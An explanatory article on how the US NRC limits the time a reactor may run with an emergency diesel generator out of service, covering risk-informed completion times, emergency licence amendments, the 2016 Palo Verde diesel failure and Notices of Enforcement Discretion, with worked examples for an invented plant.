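A licensee can offer compensatory measures to lower the calculated risk, such as testing the other diesel generator before planned work starts. It may count only measures it is not already relying on, and it must show the risk with and without them. If the NRC approves the change, the measures become part of the plant's licensing basis.

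For a one-time extension, made by amending the licence for a single occasion, the NRC allows an ICCDP of up to 1 × 10⁻⁵ if the licensee takes effective compensatory measures. The invented plant would take 122 days to reach that figure. The NRC would not necessarily grant 122 days, because it describes its limits as approximate and tells licensees not to submit requests that rest on PRA results alone.

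### Risk control during planned maintenance

A licensee may take a working diesel out of service for an overhaul and use the same 72-hour completion time that applies when a diesel fails. According to the NRC, a component may be down for maintenance 3 to 10 times as often as it fails.

The main control on planned outages is 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4), part of a regulation known as the Maintenance Rule. Before a licensee carries out maintenance, including tests and repairs, it must assess and manage any increase in risk that may result. An industry guideline that the NRC has endorsed, NUMARC 93-01, sorts planned work by the probability of core damage that it would add:

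- Below 1 × 10⁻⁶, the plant's normal work controls are enough.
- Between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, the licensee should take specific actions to manage the risk, such as protecting the equipment that is still working or having parts and staff ready for a quick repair.
- Above 1 × 10⁻⁵, it should not normally enter the state by choice.

The numbers are the same as those for completion times because the NRC took them from this guideline for consistency. They are conventions. At the invented plant, 1 × 10⁻⁶ is a tenth of the core damage risk of a normal year, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ equals the risk of the full year.

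An assessment under 50.65(a)(4) cannot lengthen a completion time. At the invented plant, it would put 12 days of diesel maintenance within normal work controls, but the licensee would still have only 72 hours. The assessment can change when the work is done. A licensee might postpone the overhaul because a forecast storm makes a loss of grid power more likely, or because a crew is due to test equipment on the other train. The NRC accepts qualitative assessments.

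Some licensees must make the same assessment even when no maintenance is under way. The Technical Specifications Task Force's *Transmittal of Revised Risk-Informed End State Travelers* (2009) concerns model amendments, called travelers, that let plants end certain shutdowns in a hotter state. A licensee that adopts the traveler for Combustion Engineering reactors must commit to a 50.65(a)(4) assessment every time it uses the new end state.

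### Risk-informed completion times

A licensee calculates a risk-informed completion time (RICT) from the actual state of the plant. The method is in NEI 06-09, guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. A plant can add the method to its technical specifications by adopting TSTF-505, a standard change known as a traveler.

The original completion time remains the default, so a licensee with one broken diesel still has 72 hours. If it expects to need longer, it must calculate a RICT before the 72 hours expire. It adds up the probability of core damage from the moment the plant entered the Condition and compares the total with these thresholds:

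| Point reached | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Added core damage probability of 1 × 10⁻⁶ | The licensee must have risk management actions in place |
| Added core damage probability of 1 × 10⁻⁵ | The RICT expires |
| 30 days, whatever the calculated risk | The RICT expires |

The limits for a large early release are again ten times lower, and whichever limit is reached first applies. A licensee may not choose to enter a state in which the core damage frequency reaches 1 × 10⁻³ per year, even briefly.

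At the hypothetical plant, the licensee would have to take risk management actions by day 12. The outage would not reach the risk threshold for expiry until day 122, so the 30-day maximum applies. By day 30, it would have added 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the probability of core damage, a quarter of what that threshold permits.

The result changes if more equipment fails. Suppose the plant loses one of its two grid circuits on day 10 and the CDF rises from 4 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. By then the plant has used 8 × 10⁻⁷ of its allowance. At the new rate the total reaches 1 × 10⁻⁶ about 4 hours after the circuit is lost and 1 × 10⁻⁵ after about 8.6 days, so the RICT now ends about 18.6 days after the diesel failed.

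The licensee must recalculate before any planned change in the plant's state. After an unplanned change, it must do so within 12 hours or the fixed completion time for the new Condition, whichever is shorter. In this example both are 12 hours, so the crew could meet the deadline and still learn that risk management actions had been due 8 hours earlier. A careful crew would protect the remaining equipment straight away, without waiting for the result.

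Because the licensee does not need the NRC's agreement for each use, the NRC examines the PRA before it approves the programme. The PRA must represent the plant as built and operated, and cover fires and floods inside the plant as well as equipment failures. The licensee may account for other hazards, such as earthquakes, with a model or a deliberately high estimate of the risk. Independent reviewers check the PRA against a standard that the NRC endorses in Regulatory Guide 1.200. The plant's total CDF should also be below 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year.

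A RICT is not available when the plant has lost a safety function, which is why the Westinghouse template offers one for a single broken diesel and none for two. In 2016 the NRC suspended its approval of an earlier version of TSTF-505 after problems came up in its reviews of plants' applications. The version it approved in 2018 added this exclusion by offering no RICTs for conditions in which every train of a system is inoperable. The Technical Specifications Task Force made a similar correction to its amendment on shutdown states. After a question from the NRC, it found two specifications under which the plant could have stopped at hot shutdown with a safety function lost, and it restored the requirement to go to cold shutdown in those cases.

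The South Texas Project, a two-reactor plant, was the first pilot and received approval in 2007. The Vogtle plant in Georgia followed in 2017 as the pilot for plants that use the standard specifications. After the 2018 revision the NRC approved programmes at many other plants. The number of approvals does not show how often licensees use the programmes. Each plant keeps the calculations in its own records, so the number of RICTs and the risk they added would have to come from the plants or from inspectors. A licence gives the thresholds and the 30-day maximum, but not how long the plant may run with a particular pump broken.

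### How far to trust the calculation

A PRA is always incomplete, partly by design. Analysts discard combinations of failures whose likelihood falls below a cut-off, because the model would otherwise be unmanageable. A combination of three rare failures may fall below the cut-off but become likely enough to matter once one of the three has happened. The NRC therefore warns analysts to lower the cut-off when they calculate the risk with equipment out, and to lower it further when several components are out. The model also omits failure mechanisms that nobody has thought of, and lowering the cut-off does not add them.

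Common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several copies of the same equipment, has a large effect on the time allowed. Suppose each of the invented plant's diesels has a 1% chance of failing to start, and that 5% of those failures have a cause that would also disable the other diesel. The chance that diesel 2 fails stays near 1% if diesel 1 is out for a planned overhaul, but rises to about 6% if diesel 1 is out because it broke, because the same cause may disable both.

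The invented plant's figure of 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year applies to the planned overhaul. If the whole increase in CDF depends on diesel 2 failing, the increase after a breakdown is six times as large, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ per year. The plant would reach 1 × 10⁻⁶ in 2 days instead of 12, and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in 20 days instead of 122. The RICT would therefore be 20 days rather than the 30-day maximum. Once the crew has shown that diesel 2 does not have the fault, the longer times apply again.

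If the crew has not finished looking for a shared fault when the fixed completion time ends, the RICT rules require the licensee either to include the higher chance of a common-cause failure in its calculation or to take extra measures to protect the equipment that performs the same function. At this plant, the first option gives a limit of 20 days and the second leaves it at 30, so a licensee short of time would have reason to prefer the second.

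A broader objection concerns the CDF itself. Wortman, Kee and Nelson (2020), in *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA*, argue that PRA always understates risk. They describe a plant by its hazard *h(t)*, the chance of core damage in the next instant given that none has happened yet. The probability of core damage by time *t* is then

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

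Standard PRA treats core damage as an event with a constant rate, so it replaces *h(t)* with the CDF and the probability becomes 1 − exp(−CDF × t). But real equipment wears out. Wortman and colleagues assume that the hazard falls only when maintenance succeeds and never drops below *h(0)*, its value when the plant is as good as new. The integral is then at least *h(0)* × *t*, so the true probability is at least as high as it would be with a constant hazard of *h(0)*. They conclude that a PRA gives only a lower bound on the risk, and that this bound is uninformative because nobody can say how far the true risk is above it.

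The inequality holds, but the conclusion about PRA depends on the CDF equaling *h(0)*. Analysts take many failure rates from operating records, which include equipment that is worn or overdue for maintenance, so the resulting CDF is closer to an average over the maintenance cycle. That average is too high just after an overhaul and too low just before the next one, and the proof does not show that it understates the risk over many years.

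The objection is stronger for a completion time than for a yearly average, because a completion time depends on the hazard during the particular days when the diesel is out. If diesel 2 is near the end of its maintenance cycle then, the average failure rate understates its hazard. But the argument gives no way to calculate a corrected time, and Wortman and colleagues regard the size of the error as an open question.

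The NRC generally treats PRA as one input to its decisions, and did so before the paper was published. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, it permits only small increases in risk, and only where enough defence in depth and safety margin remain. The guide also describes a more generous policy that the NRC could have adopted, which would have let licensees drop any measure that was not needed for adequate protection of the public and either did little to reduce risk or cost too much for its benefit. The NRC chose the stricter policy because the estimates are uncertain and new safety issues keep emerging in a mature industry. Defence in depth is meant to cover the failures that no model includes.

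This reply matters for time limits only if defence in depth sometimes changes the number of days allowed. In a RICT programme its effect is visible in two places, the ban on RICTs after a loss of function and the 30-day maximum. At the invented plant, with diesel 1 out for an overhaul, the added risk could be four times the estimate before a 30-day outage reached 1 × 10⁻⁵. This margin for error shrinks as the equipment becomes more important. Once an outage raises the CDF by more than about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, the calculated time is shorter than 30 days and the maximum gives no protection against an error in the model. The method therefore relies most on the PRA when the outage is most dangerous.

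The NRC also argues that changes to completion times are relatively insensitive to uncertainty in the PRA, because the same uncertain inputs affect both frequencies in the formula and a longer outage only exposes the plant for longer to a familiar kind of risk. The argument holds if the model leaves the same amount out of both frequencies, because the subtraction cancels the error. If the model understates both by a factor of three, the difference is also three times too small, and the 12 days in the example should be 4.

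The specifications generally do not limit how often a plant may enter the same Condition, so total outage time can grow even when each outage stays within its limit. If the invented plant used the full 30 days four times in a year, it would add 1 × 10⁻⁵ to its chance of core damage that year, doubling it. Longer allowed times also make overlapping outages more likely. The NRC notes that overlaps have little effect on a plant's average risk, but that the risk while they last can be large.

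Two checks deal with accumulated risk. Under NEI 06-09, a licensee periodically adds up the risk from its RICTs and compares it with the yearly limits in Regulatory Guide 1.174. Under the Maintenance Rule, it sets performance criteria for its equipment. If a diesel misses them after its allowed outage time is extended, the NRC expects the licensee to consider whether the extension contributed, and the remedy may be to shorten the time again. Both checks use past outages, so a plant can run above its intended average risk for months before either check shows it.

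## Changing the licence before the time runs out

A licensee that expects a repair to overrun its completion time can ask the NRC to amend the licence. The NRC tells its staff to use amendments rather than enforcement discretion whenever possible. An amendment gives the plant a new limit it can meet, whereas discretion leaves the plant in breach of an unchanged licence. The public also has a right to comment on an amendment and to ask for a hearing, although in urgent cases the NRC can act first.

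### Normal, exigent and emergency amendments

The procedures are in 10 CFR 50.91, which FindLaw reproduces. With every request, the licensee must send the NRC an analysis of whether the change involves a "significant hazards consideration". It does not if it would avoid all of these:

- a significant increase in the probability or consequences of an accident that the licensee has already evaluated;
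- the possibility of a new or different kind of accident;
- a significant reduction in a margin of safety.

The NRC describes this as a procedural standard that determines whether a hearing must come before the amendment. The NRC still has to find separately that the change is safe. If there is no significant hazard, it may issue the amendment even if it has received opposing comments and a request for a hearing is pending, and hold the hearing later. If there is a significant hazard, it must offer a hearing first, even in an emergency. The exception is when the public is in imminent danger, in which case the NRC acts by order or rule.

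For changes without a significant hazard, the three routes differ mainly in what happens before the decision:

| Route | When it applies | Public comment before the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | There is time for full notice | 30 days |
| Exigent, 50.91(a)(6) | The NRC and the licensee must act too quickly for 30 days' notice | At least two weeks after a Federal Register notice, or a reasonable opportunity after a notice in local media |
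| Emergency, 50.91(a)(5) | Delay would shut the plant down, cut its power, or stop it restarting or raising power | None required |

The normal route takes much longer than 30 days. In the Federal Register (2017) for 31 January, the NRC listed amendments it had just issued after full notice, which it had taken from under four months to almost a year to approve. One of them gave Unit 2 of the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee a one-time extension of two test intervals. A licensee knows a test deadline months ahead, so it has time for this route.

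A diesel generator can break without such warning. If the completion time is 72 hours, only an emergency amendment is fast enough, and the licensee has to write its technical case and the staff have to review it within that time. A plant with 10 or 14 days could in principle use the exigent route with a notice in local media, for which the regulation sets no minimum comment period. The other form of the exigent route, a Federal Register notice with two weeks for comment, would take too long for that plant but becomes realistic with 30 days. When only hours remain, even an emergency amendment may be too slow, and the licensee may need enforcement discretion until the amendment is issued.

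A licensee could exploit this by applying late, since a late request avoids public comment. The regulation therefore requires the licensee to explain why the emergency arose and why it could not be avoided. If the NRC decides that the licensee created the emergency by failing to apply in time, it will not waive notice and comment. Under a similar rule for the exigent route, the NRC considers whether the licensee used its best efforts to apply promptly. Without the fast route, a plant with days left would normally have to shut down, because its time would run out before the comment period ended.

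The licensee must also send a copy of its request to the state where the plant is located. In an emergency the NRC tries to telephone the state's official, but the state cannot veto or postpone the amendment.

Part 53, the newer licensing route, has its own sections on public notice, state consultation and the significant-hazards test, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the federal regulations. The rule that the NRC proposed in July 2026, which is not yet final, would not change 50.36. But its changes to the General Design Criteria could affect amendments, because the staff judge requests for longer diesel outages partly against the criterion on electric power.

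### Departing from the licence to protect the public

10 CFR 50.54(x) lets a licensee depart from its licence without asking the NRC first, but only in an emergency, when it must act immediately to protect public health and safety and can see no action within the licence that would give adequate or equivalent protection. A licensed senior operator must approve the departure. The NRC proposed the rule because licensees had been reluctant to respond to emergencies in ways that their licences restricted. The NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) proposed further guidance on these departures.

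If a pipe breaks and the operators can keep the fuel covered only by running a pump in a way that the specifications forbid, 50.54(x) allows them to run it. A crew whose diesel repair needs one more day is in a different position, because it can shut down safely within its licence. The shutdown would cost money and carry some risk, but the public is in no immediate danger. The ordinary risk of a shutdown is not enough to justify using 50.54(x). The crew would have a better case if the shutdown itself posed an immediate danger, for instance because it needed the equipment that had failed.

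"Emergency" means a danger to the public in 50.54(x), but in 50.91(a)(5) it means that a plant will have to shut down, reduce power or stay shut down unless the NRC acts quickly. The NRC can therefore issue an emergency amendment for a plant where no accident is under way, as it did twice for the Palo Verde plant in Arizona.

### The diesel failure at Palo Verde

Palo Verde has three pressurized-water reactors, each with two emergency diesel generators. Its licence originally allowed 72 hours with one diesel out of service. The operator, Arizona Public Service, applied to extend this to 10 days (*Proposed Changes to Technical Specifications 3.8.1, 3.8.3, and 3.4.9*), and the NRC agreed in December 2006 (NRC, *Palo Verde, Units 1, 2, and 3*, 2006).

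At 03:02 on 15 December 2016, with Palo Verde Unit 3 at full power, workers started its train B diesel for a routine test. At 03:56 a connecting rod in cylinder 9 broke, and the engine threw oil and metal onto the floor. According to the NRC's special inspection report, *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (2017), operators declared the diesel inoperable in the same minute. They also declared an Alert, the second-lowest of the NRC's four emergency classes. The Alert ended at 06:36, and nobody was hurt.

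The 10 days would have ended on Christmas morning. Arizona Public Service knew that the repair would take longer, and it asked for more time in two steps:

| Date | Step | Total time allowed | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2016 | Diesel fails | 10 days | 25 December |
| 21 December | Licensee requests 21 days | | |
| 23 December | NRC issues first emergency amendment | 21 days | 5 January |
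| 30 December | Licensee requests 62 days | | |
| 4 January 2017 | NRC issues second emergency amendment | 62 days | 15 February |

All the totals count from the original failure, so the second amendment allowed 41 more days than the first. The reactor ran for 57 days without the diesel, according to an Arizona Republic article excerpted by the Society of Environmental Journalists (SEJ, 2017).

*Issuance of Emergency License Amendment to Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station* (Lewis, 2016), an NRC official's note to the Commissioners' offices, lists the compensatory measures for the first extension. The licensee brought in three portable diesel generators, in addition to the plant's two permanent station blackout generators. It also counted on a portable pump that could feed the steam generators, part of the FLEX equipment that US plants acquired after the 2011 Fukushima accident. It agreed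 not to schedule discretionary maintenance on the other diesel, the blackout generators, the switchyard, or the lines and transformers that supply the unit.

The staff approved the 21 days on deterministic grounds, mainly that the plant had several other ways to power its safety equipment and cool the reactor, although they also looked at the licensee's risk figures. For the 62 days they used the risk-informed method in Regulatory Guide 1.177. They found that the added risk was well within the guide's limits and that pipe-break accidents contributed little to it.

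### Objections to the extensions

Some of the strongest opposition came from within the NRC. Troy Pruett, who directed the reactor projects division in the region that includes Palo Verde, filed a formal dissent against each amendment. Someone leaked the documents to the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose nuclear safety director described them in *Nuclear Leaks* (Lochbaum, 2017).

One objection concerned a large pipe break combined with a loss of grid power, when the pumps would need electricity almost at once. If it had been working, the broken diesel would have started automatically and powered its loads within 40 seconds. The dissent estimated that starting the substitutes by hand would take at least 20 minutes, so in that accident the plant would have depended on the remaining diesel.

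The NRC answered this point in March 2017, when it rejected Roy Mathew's petition to withdraw the amendments. It relied on the 1980 letter, under which a plant already in a Condition need not assume a further failure. The surviving diesel could handle the accident alone. The staff's risk analysis included pipe breaks, so Lochbaum went too far when he wrote that they had merely assumed one would not happen. However, the 1980 letter justifies a temporary relaxation without specifying whether 62 days still counts as temporary. The NRC came close to conceding this in a September 2017 letter to Lochbaum, which described the issue as how far to allow operation without single-failure protection.

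A second objection was that the NRC had approved the extensions before it understood the failure. *Palo Verde* (Lochbaum, 2017) reports five connecting-rod failures in this type of diesel at US plants, two of them in the same cylinder of this engine. The special inspection team arrived on 6 February, more than a month after the second amendment, although the NRC's resident inspectors had followed the requests from the start.

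The NRC team found that the 1986 failure in the same cylinder had most probably led to the new one. The earlier failure had left the crankshaft's housing slightly out of line, and the strain eventually cracked the rod. An ultrasonic test in October 2013 could not have found the crack, which was still too small for the equipment to detect. The licensee found no sign of a shared fault in the plant's other five diesels, and the inspectors found no violations.

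These results support the staff's judgement that the fault was unique to one engine, but they came later. On 4 January the question was still open enough that the second amendment required a shutdown if the cause turned out to threaten the other diesel. The first amendment had no such condition. According to Lochbaum's *NRC's Decision Making* (2017), an NRC panel that reviewed Pruett's dissents found that the staff could not adequately explain this omission and had not independently checked the licensee's risk figures for the first amendment.

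An NRC analyst's estimate shows why the shared fault mattered. To decide whether the failure merited a special inspection, the analyst calculated the added probability of core damage over the 30 days before it, assuming that the cause was common to both diesels. The result was 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, without credit for the portable generators. At the same rate, 62 days would add about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, which is below the limit of 1 × 10⁻⁵ for a one-time extension with compensatory measures, but not by much. The staff found a wider margin, probably because they ruled out a common cause, credited the temporary equipment, or both.

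Critics also cited NRC precedents and a 2012 staff guide, Branch Technical Position 8-8, under which a request for more than 14 days with a diesel generator out of service "should not be considered by the staff for review". The NRC replied that Palo Verde met the guide's intent because it had enough backup power to reach and hold cold shutdown, and that the 14-day figure might need updating because plants now had FLEX equipment. But the panel concluded that the staff had not strictly followed the guide and said that they should document and justify such departures.

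The closest precedent was the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan, whose owner asked in May 2015 to run Unit 1 for up to 65 days with one diesel generator. The NRC staff said they would refuse, so the owner withdrew the request and shut the reactor down for about two months. The NRC said it treated Palo Verde differently because Cook's owner could not identify the root cause, rule out a shared fault or show that its PRA was good enough. Those are good reasons to treat the plants differently. But the staff had also cited Cook's inability to survive a pipe break, a loss of grid power and a failure of the remaining diesel together, and the NRC now said that citing this was a mistake. Without that reason, the Cook refusal is weaker support for the argument that Palo Verde had to meet the same test. According to Lochbaum, the panel saw no difference between the two requests.

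The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* makes another comparison. In 2007 the NRC issued a White finding, the second-lowest of its four grades, because a Unit 3 diesel had been out of action for 18 days while the reactor ran. That outage put the plant in a similar physical state for less than a third as long as the 2016 outage. However, a White finding also reflects a failure in the licensee's performance, and the inspectors found no such failure in 2016.

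None of the procedures for challenging the amendments could have changed the outcome in time. Mathew filed his petition on 23 January, after the first amendment had expired. The review board declined on 1 February to order an immediate shutdown, and by the time of the final rejection on 30 March the second amendment had expired too. Requesting a hearing would have been no quicker, because the standard notice gives people 60 days after publication to request one and the second amendment lasted only 42 days. The panel reported in June, and a majority held that the staff had been right to approve both amendments.

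In its September letter, the NRC admitted that it could have documented its reasoning on the design criteria more clearly. It was also reviewing whether to limit the length of one-time extensions even when risk calculations supported them. One staff reviewer formally declined to concur in the letter. In May 2019 Palo Verde adopted risk-informed completion times, according to the NRC's *Palo Verde Nuclear Generating Station, Units 1, 2, and 3* (2019). The programme limits these times to 30 days. The NRC had allowed more than twice that for the broken diesel, so another repair that long would still need its agreement.

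## Requesting and deciding a Notice of Enforcement Discretion

The NRC took two days to issue Palo Verde's first emergency amendment and five to issue the second. A licensee with a 72-hour completion time may not have time to wait for an amendment, particularly if its mechanics find on the last day that they need another part. It can then ask for a Notice of Enforcement Discretion (NOED), which an NRC manager can grant during a telephone call.

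The authority for Notices of Enforcement Discretion is section 3.8 of the Enforcement Policy, in which the Commission sets out how it deals with violations. The procedure is in Appendix F of the NRC's Enforcement Manual (edition dated 26 December 2023). The manual is internal guidance, and the NRC warns that failing to follow it does not invalidate an enforcement action.

Under a NOED, the NRC agrees beforehand not to act on a licence violation for a stated period. The licence does not change, so the licensee still violates it. Suppose diesel 1 at the invented plant fails at 08:00 on Monday 1 June and is still under repair at 08:00 on Thursday. If the crew shuts the reactor down to Mode 3 by 14:00 that day, the licensee has complied with its specifications. If the licensee instead gets a NOED and stays at full power, it is in violation after 14:00.

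The agreement covers only that violation. If poor maintenance broke the diesel, the NRC will normally still take enforcement action over the maintenance. The licensee must also file every report the regulations require.

### When a licensee may ask

The NRC considers a request only if there is too little time for an amendment or other licensing action. Compliance must also involve at least one of the following:

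- a potentially unnecessary change in the plant's state that could challenge its safety systems;
- a potentially unnecessary shutdown or cut in power, with no matching benefit to health and safety;
- a test, inspection or realignment of equipment that may be wrong for the plant's present condition;
- a potentially unnecessary delay in starting up, again with no matching benefit;
- a possible shutdown during severe weather that would make a weak grid weaker.

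The NRC may also use a NOED to cover the short time that it needs to process an emergency or exigent amendment.

Most of these grounds rest on the NRC's view that a reactor is safest either at power or in cold shutdown, and that moving between the two can add risk. Appendix F contains no figures for this risk, and the staff who studied it after the 1982 McGuire event found it too hard to quantify. The ground for startups is harder to justify on the NRC's view, because a plant waiting in cold shutdown is already in one of the two safest states. That ground could let a licensee start up a plant with a broken diesel, which LCO 3.0.4 would otherwise prevent.

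The NRC will not use a NOED for any of these purposes:

- to let a licensee enter a Condition deliberately for planned maintenance, or to troubleshoot maintenance problems;
- to cover a violation that has already occurred;
- to allow what the NRC has already refused, on technical grounds, in a request to change the specification over the same issue;
- to let a plant operate beyond a safety limit;
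- to excuse a breach of a regulation, as opposed to a licence condition;
- to resolve problems with operators' own licences.

An overhaul that takes longer than planned therefore gets no relief. The exception is that further testing may qualify if routine diagnostic work uncovers a previously unknown failure.

Because a NOED cannot cover a past violation, the licensee has to request one early. If the completion time ends before the staff decide, the licensee must begin the required actions while it keeps arguing its case. At the invented plant, the crew would start reducing power after 08:00 on Thursday. The NRC could apparently still grant the request until 14:00, because the plant would not yet have violated anything.

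The exclusion for refused amendments stops a licensee from taking a rejected case to a different NRC manager. Read literally, it applies only after a denial, so it might not have covered D.C. Cook, whose owner withdrew its request before any denial.

The guidance on foresight is less consistent. The NRC tells its staff not to rule out a NOED solely because the licensee knew something that could have prevented the problem, but it says it will grant one only if the licensee could not reasonably have avoided the situation. The staff should probably consider such a request but count the earlier knowledge against it. If a diesel generator's performance has been declining for months, they will look at what the licensee did about it, including whether it discussed the trend with the NRC or applied for an amendment. A licensee that could have applied for an amendment may not wait until a NOED is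 the only option.

The NRC told licensees in 2001 that a valid request for enforcement discretion does not reflect badly on them unless they planned poorly or were slow to correct the problem.

Plants with a risk-informed completion time programme should seldom need a NOED, since the programme can allow them up to 30 days to restore equipment, which is usually long enough to obtain an amendment. The NRC expects only "exceptionally rare circumstances" to justify a NOED at such a plant. It does not consider requests from plants that it has placed under special oversight during a long shutdown.

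### The eight points of a request

The licensee must address eight points, first orally and then in writing. Under the checklist at the end of Appendix F, the staff refuse the request if it fails on any one of them.

In the invented case, the mechanics open diesel 1 and find a damaged bearing at 14:00 on Wednesday, 18 hours before the completion time ends. The licensee asks for 72 more hours, until 08:00 on Sunday.

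| Point | What the licensee must do | Answer at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain why an amendment will not work and why it could not reasonably have avoided the need | 18 hours are left, and nobody could see the bearing until the engine was open |
| 2 | Identify the requirement it will violate, when the plant entered the Condition and when the time expires | LCO 3.8.1, Condition B, from 08:00 Monday to 08:00 Thursday |
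| 3 | Show that it understands the cause, including whether the same fault could affect other equipment | A blocked line starved the bearing of oil; diesel 2's line is clear |
| 4 | Evaluate all safety and security concerns, including other broken equipment, power supplies and the weather | Nothing else is out of service; no storms are forecast |
| 5 | Give a timetable, including tests, with a high likelihood of finishing in the time requested | New bearing on Friday, fitted by noon on Saturday, test run that evening |
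| 6 | Describe compensatory measures, both those in place and those to come | No work on diesel 2 or in the switchyard; portable generator on site |
| 7 | Show that the increase in risk is no more than minimal | About 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 8 | Confirm that the plant's own safety reviewers have approved the request and that a written version will follow | Reviewers approved it on Wednesday evening |

Point 3 requires more than the specification does. Under LCO 3.8.1, the crew can satisfy the check for a shared fault by starting diesel 2, but a successful start is weak evidence that the diesel has no slowly growing defect. Palo Verde's diesel ran for 54 minutes before its connecting rod broke. For a NOED, the licensee has to explain what went wrong and why the other diesel does not have the same problem.

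Elsewhere in Appendix F, the NRC relaxes this requirement. It accepts that a licensee has no time to formally investigate the cause, and asks instead for the likely cause and a discussion of whether that cause could disable other equipment. This is a sensible compromise for a request that must be ready within hours, but it means the NRC may grant relief based on a diagnosis that later proves wrong.

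On point 5, the licensee has a reason to ask for enough time, because the NRC can extend a NOED only in limited circumstances. The invented timetable leaves about half a day of slack, so the repair would probably overrun if the bearing arrived on Saturday instead of Friday.

Compensatory measures under point 6 can work in three ways. Postponing work in the switchyard makes a loss of grid power less likely. Leaving diesel 2 alone makes it less likely to be unavailable. Rehearsing how to connect the portable generator makes the crew more likely to succeed if both other sources fail. The licensee must explain which of these effects each measure has.

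The NRC estimates that a request takes an average of 150 hours of work, including the paperwork after the decision. Its estimate in the 2019 edition of Appendix F was 85 hours. If most of the work must be done in the last 18 hours of a completion time, several people have to share it.

### What "no net increase in risk" means

The NRC grants a NOED only if it is satisfied that there will be no net increase in radiological risk to the public. Taken literally, few requests could meet this test, because running without a diesel generator raises the chance of core damage. Appendix F gives the test two looser meanings. One compares the added risk of staying at power, after compensatory measures, with the risk of the avoided shutdown. The other requires the added risk to stay within the level the plant accepts during routine maintenance, which Appendix F calls normal work control levels.

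If shutting down the invented plant carried a 3 × 10⁻⁷ chance of core damage, staying at power for three more days, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, would be slightly safer. The NRC's formula does not count the avoided shutdown risk, because it subtracts only the plant's normal risk at power. A licensee may submit a shutdown risk model as extra support.

The only numerical guidance is for the comparison with routine maintenance. The incremental conditional core damage probability (ICCDP) should be no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the equivalent probability for a large early release no more than 5 × 10⁻⁸. Analysts calculate both for the extra period alone, leaving out the first 72 hours.

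The table applies this to the invented plant, assuming that the plant's frequencies still hold once analysts remove the average outages of other equipment. The last column uses the higher figure for a breakdown whose cause may also disable diesel 2.

| Extra time | ICCDP if diesel 2 does not share the fault | ICCDP if it might |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 8.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 days | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
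| 5 days | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 7 days | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The three days requested would use half of the guidance value. The plant would reach the full value after about six days, and seven days would slightly exceed it. If the licensee cannot rule out a shared fault, a single day would use almost all of the guidance value, so the diagnosis under point 3 matters more than the number of days requested.

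The guidance figure for large early releases is a tenth of the figure for core damage, so it is the stricter of the two at any plant where more than one core damage accident in ten would lead to such a release. If the proportion at the invented plant were one in five, three days would add 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ to the probability of a large early release, just within the guidance.

The NRC states that these values "are not pass-fail criteria", and a licensee can satisfy point 7 with the numbers or "in a defensible qualitative manner". A seven-day request could therefore succeed. The licensee might, for example, add a portable generator that removes a third of the calculated risk increase, which would bring the seven-day figure down to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷. Or it might argue that the model leaves out some of the licensee's precautions. A request with a calculated risk well below the guidance value can still fail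 on another point.

This flexibility is reasonable for an uncertain calculation, but it makes the limit hard to determine. Appendix F does not define what makes a qualitative argument defensible, so a lot depends on how hard the staff press the licensee during the call.

The licensee must also identify the accident sequences that contribute most to the risk, explain how its model treats the compensatory measures, and consider fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds. In an NRC example, a boiling-water reactor has lost a pump it relies on in certain fires. The licensee could remove sources of ignition from the affected rooms and make operator errors less likely in such a fire.

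The values are strict, although they are flexible. The ICCDP limit for a one-time amendment with effective compensatory measures is 20 times as high, which means 122 days instead of six at the invented plant. Appendix F does not explain the difference, but a lower limit suits a decision that the NRC makes in hours, sometimes using a risk model it has not reviewed closely.

### The call and the decision

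Most requests should begin informally. The licensee tells the resident inspectors, who work at the plant, or its project manager at NRC headquarters that a repair may take longer than the allowed outage time. The staff first look for a way to use a license amendment instead. If a formal call is likely to fall outside office hours, the licensee should arrange a preliminary call during the day and provide a written draft of its request. If the licensee solves the problem at this stage or decides not to make a request, no further documentation is needed.

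The formal call normally takes place on a recorded line run by the NRC's Operations Center, and the NRC must tell everyone on the line that it is recording. The Regional Administrator, who heads the NRC office for the plant's region, may use an unrecorded line instead. Anyone who wants a copy of a recording must request it under the Freedom of Information Act.

At least nine NRC staff take part. Four come from the region: the Regional Administrator or a delegate, a branch chief, a risk analyst and the plant's senior resident inspector. The other five come from headquarters and include the project manager, another risk analyst and the person who runs the NOED process and compares the request with earlier ones. If someone is missing and has no replacement, the Regional Administrator decides whether to go ahead.

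The Regional Administrator has the authority to grant a NOED and may delegate that authority to a deputy or to the director or deputy director of the regional division that oversees operating reactors. Before granting one, the region must obtain the concurrence of the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, the headquarters office responsible for reactor licensing. The director of that office's Division of Operating Reactor Licensing usually gives it. Although the region knows the plant best, headquarters can see how the NRC has treated other plants. The region needs concurrence only to grant a NOED, so it can refuse one after consulting headquarters.

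The staff must not rely entirely on the licensee's account. The resident inspector checks the licensee's statements as far as practicable by looking at the equipment and reading the plant's records. The two risk analysts make their own assessment, using the licensee's figures as an input, and try to agree on a single answer. Appendix F qualifies this with "given reasonable time constraints". The staff missed this check on Palo Verde's first amendment, when they had two days, and analysts working on a NOED may have only a few hours.

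The licensee bears the burden of proof, and the NRC has no obligation to grant a request even if it meets every criterion. If the NRC grants the request, the deciding manager states which requirement it will not enforce and for how many hours. The discretion depends on the information the licensee supplied, so the licensee must contact the NRC as soon as possible if any of it changes. The manager may also list plant changes that the licensee would have to report. If the NRC denies the request, the manager must state which criteria the licensee did not satisfy.

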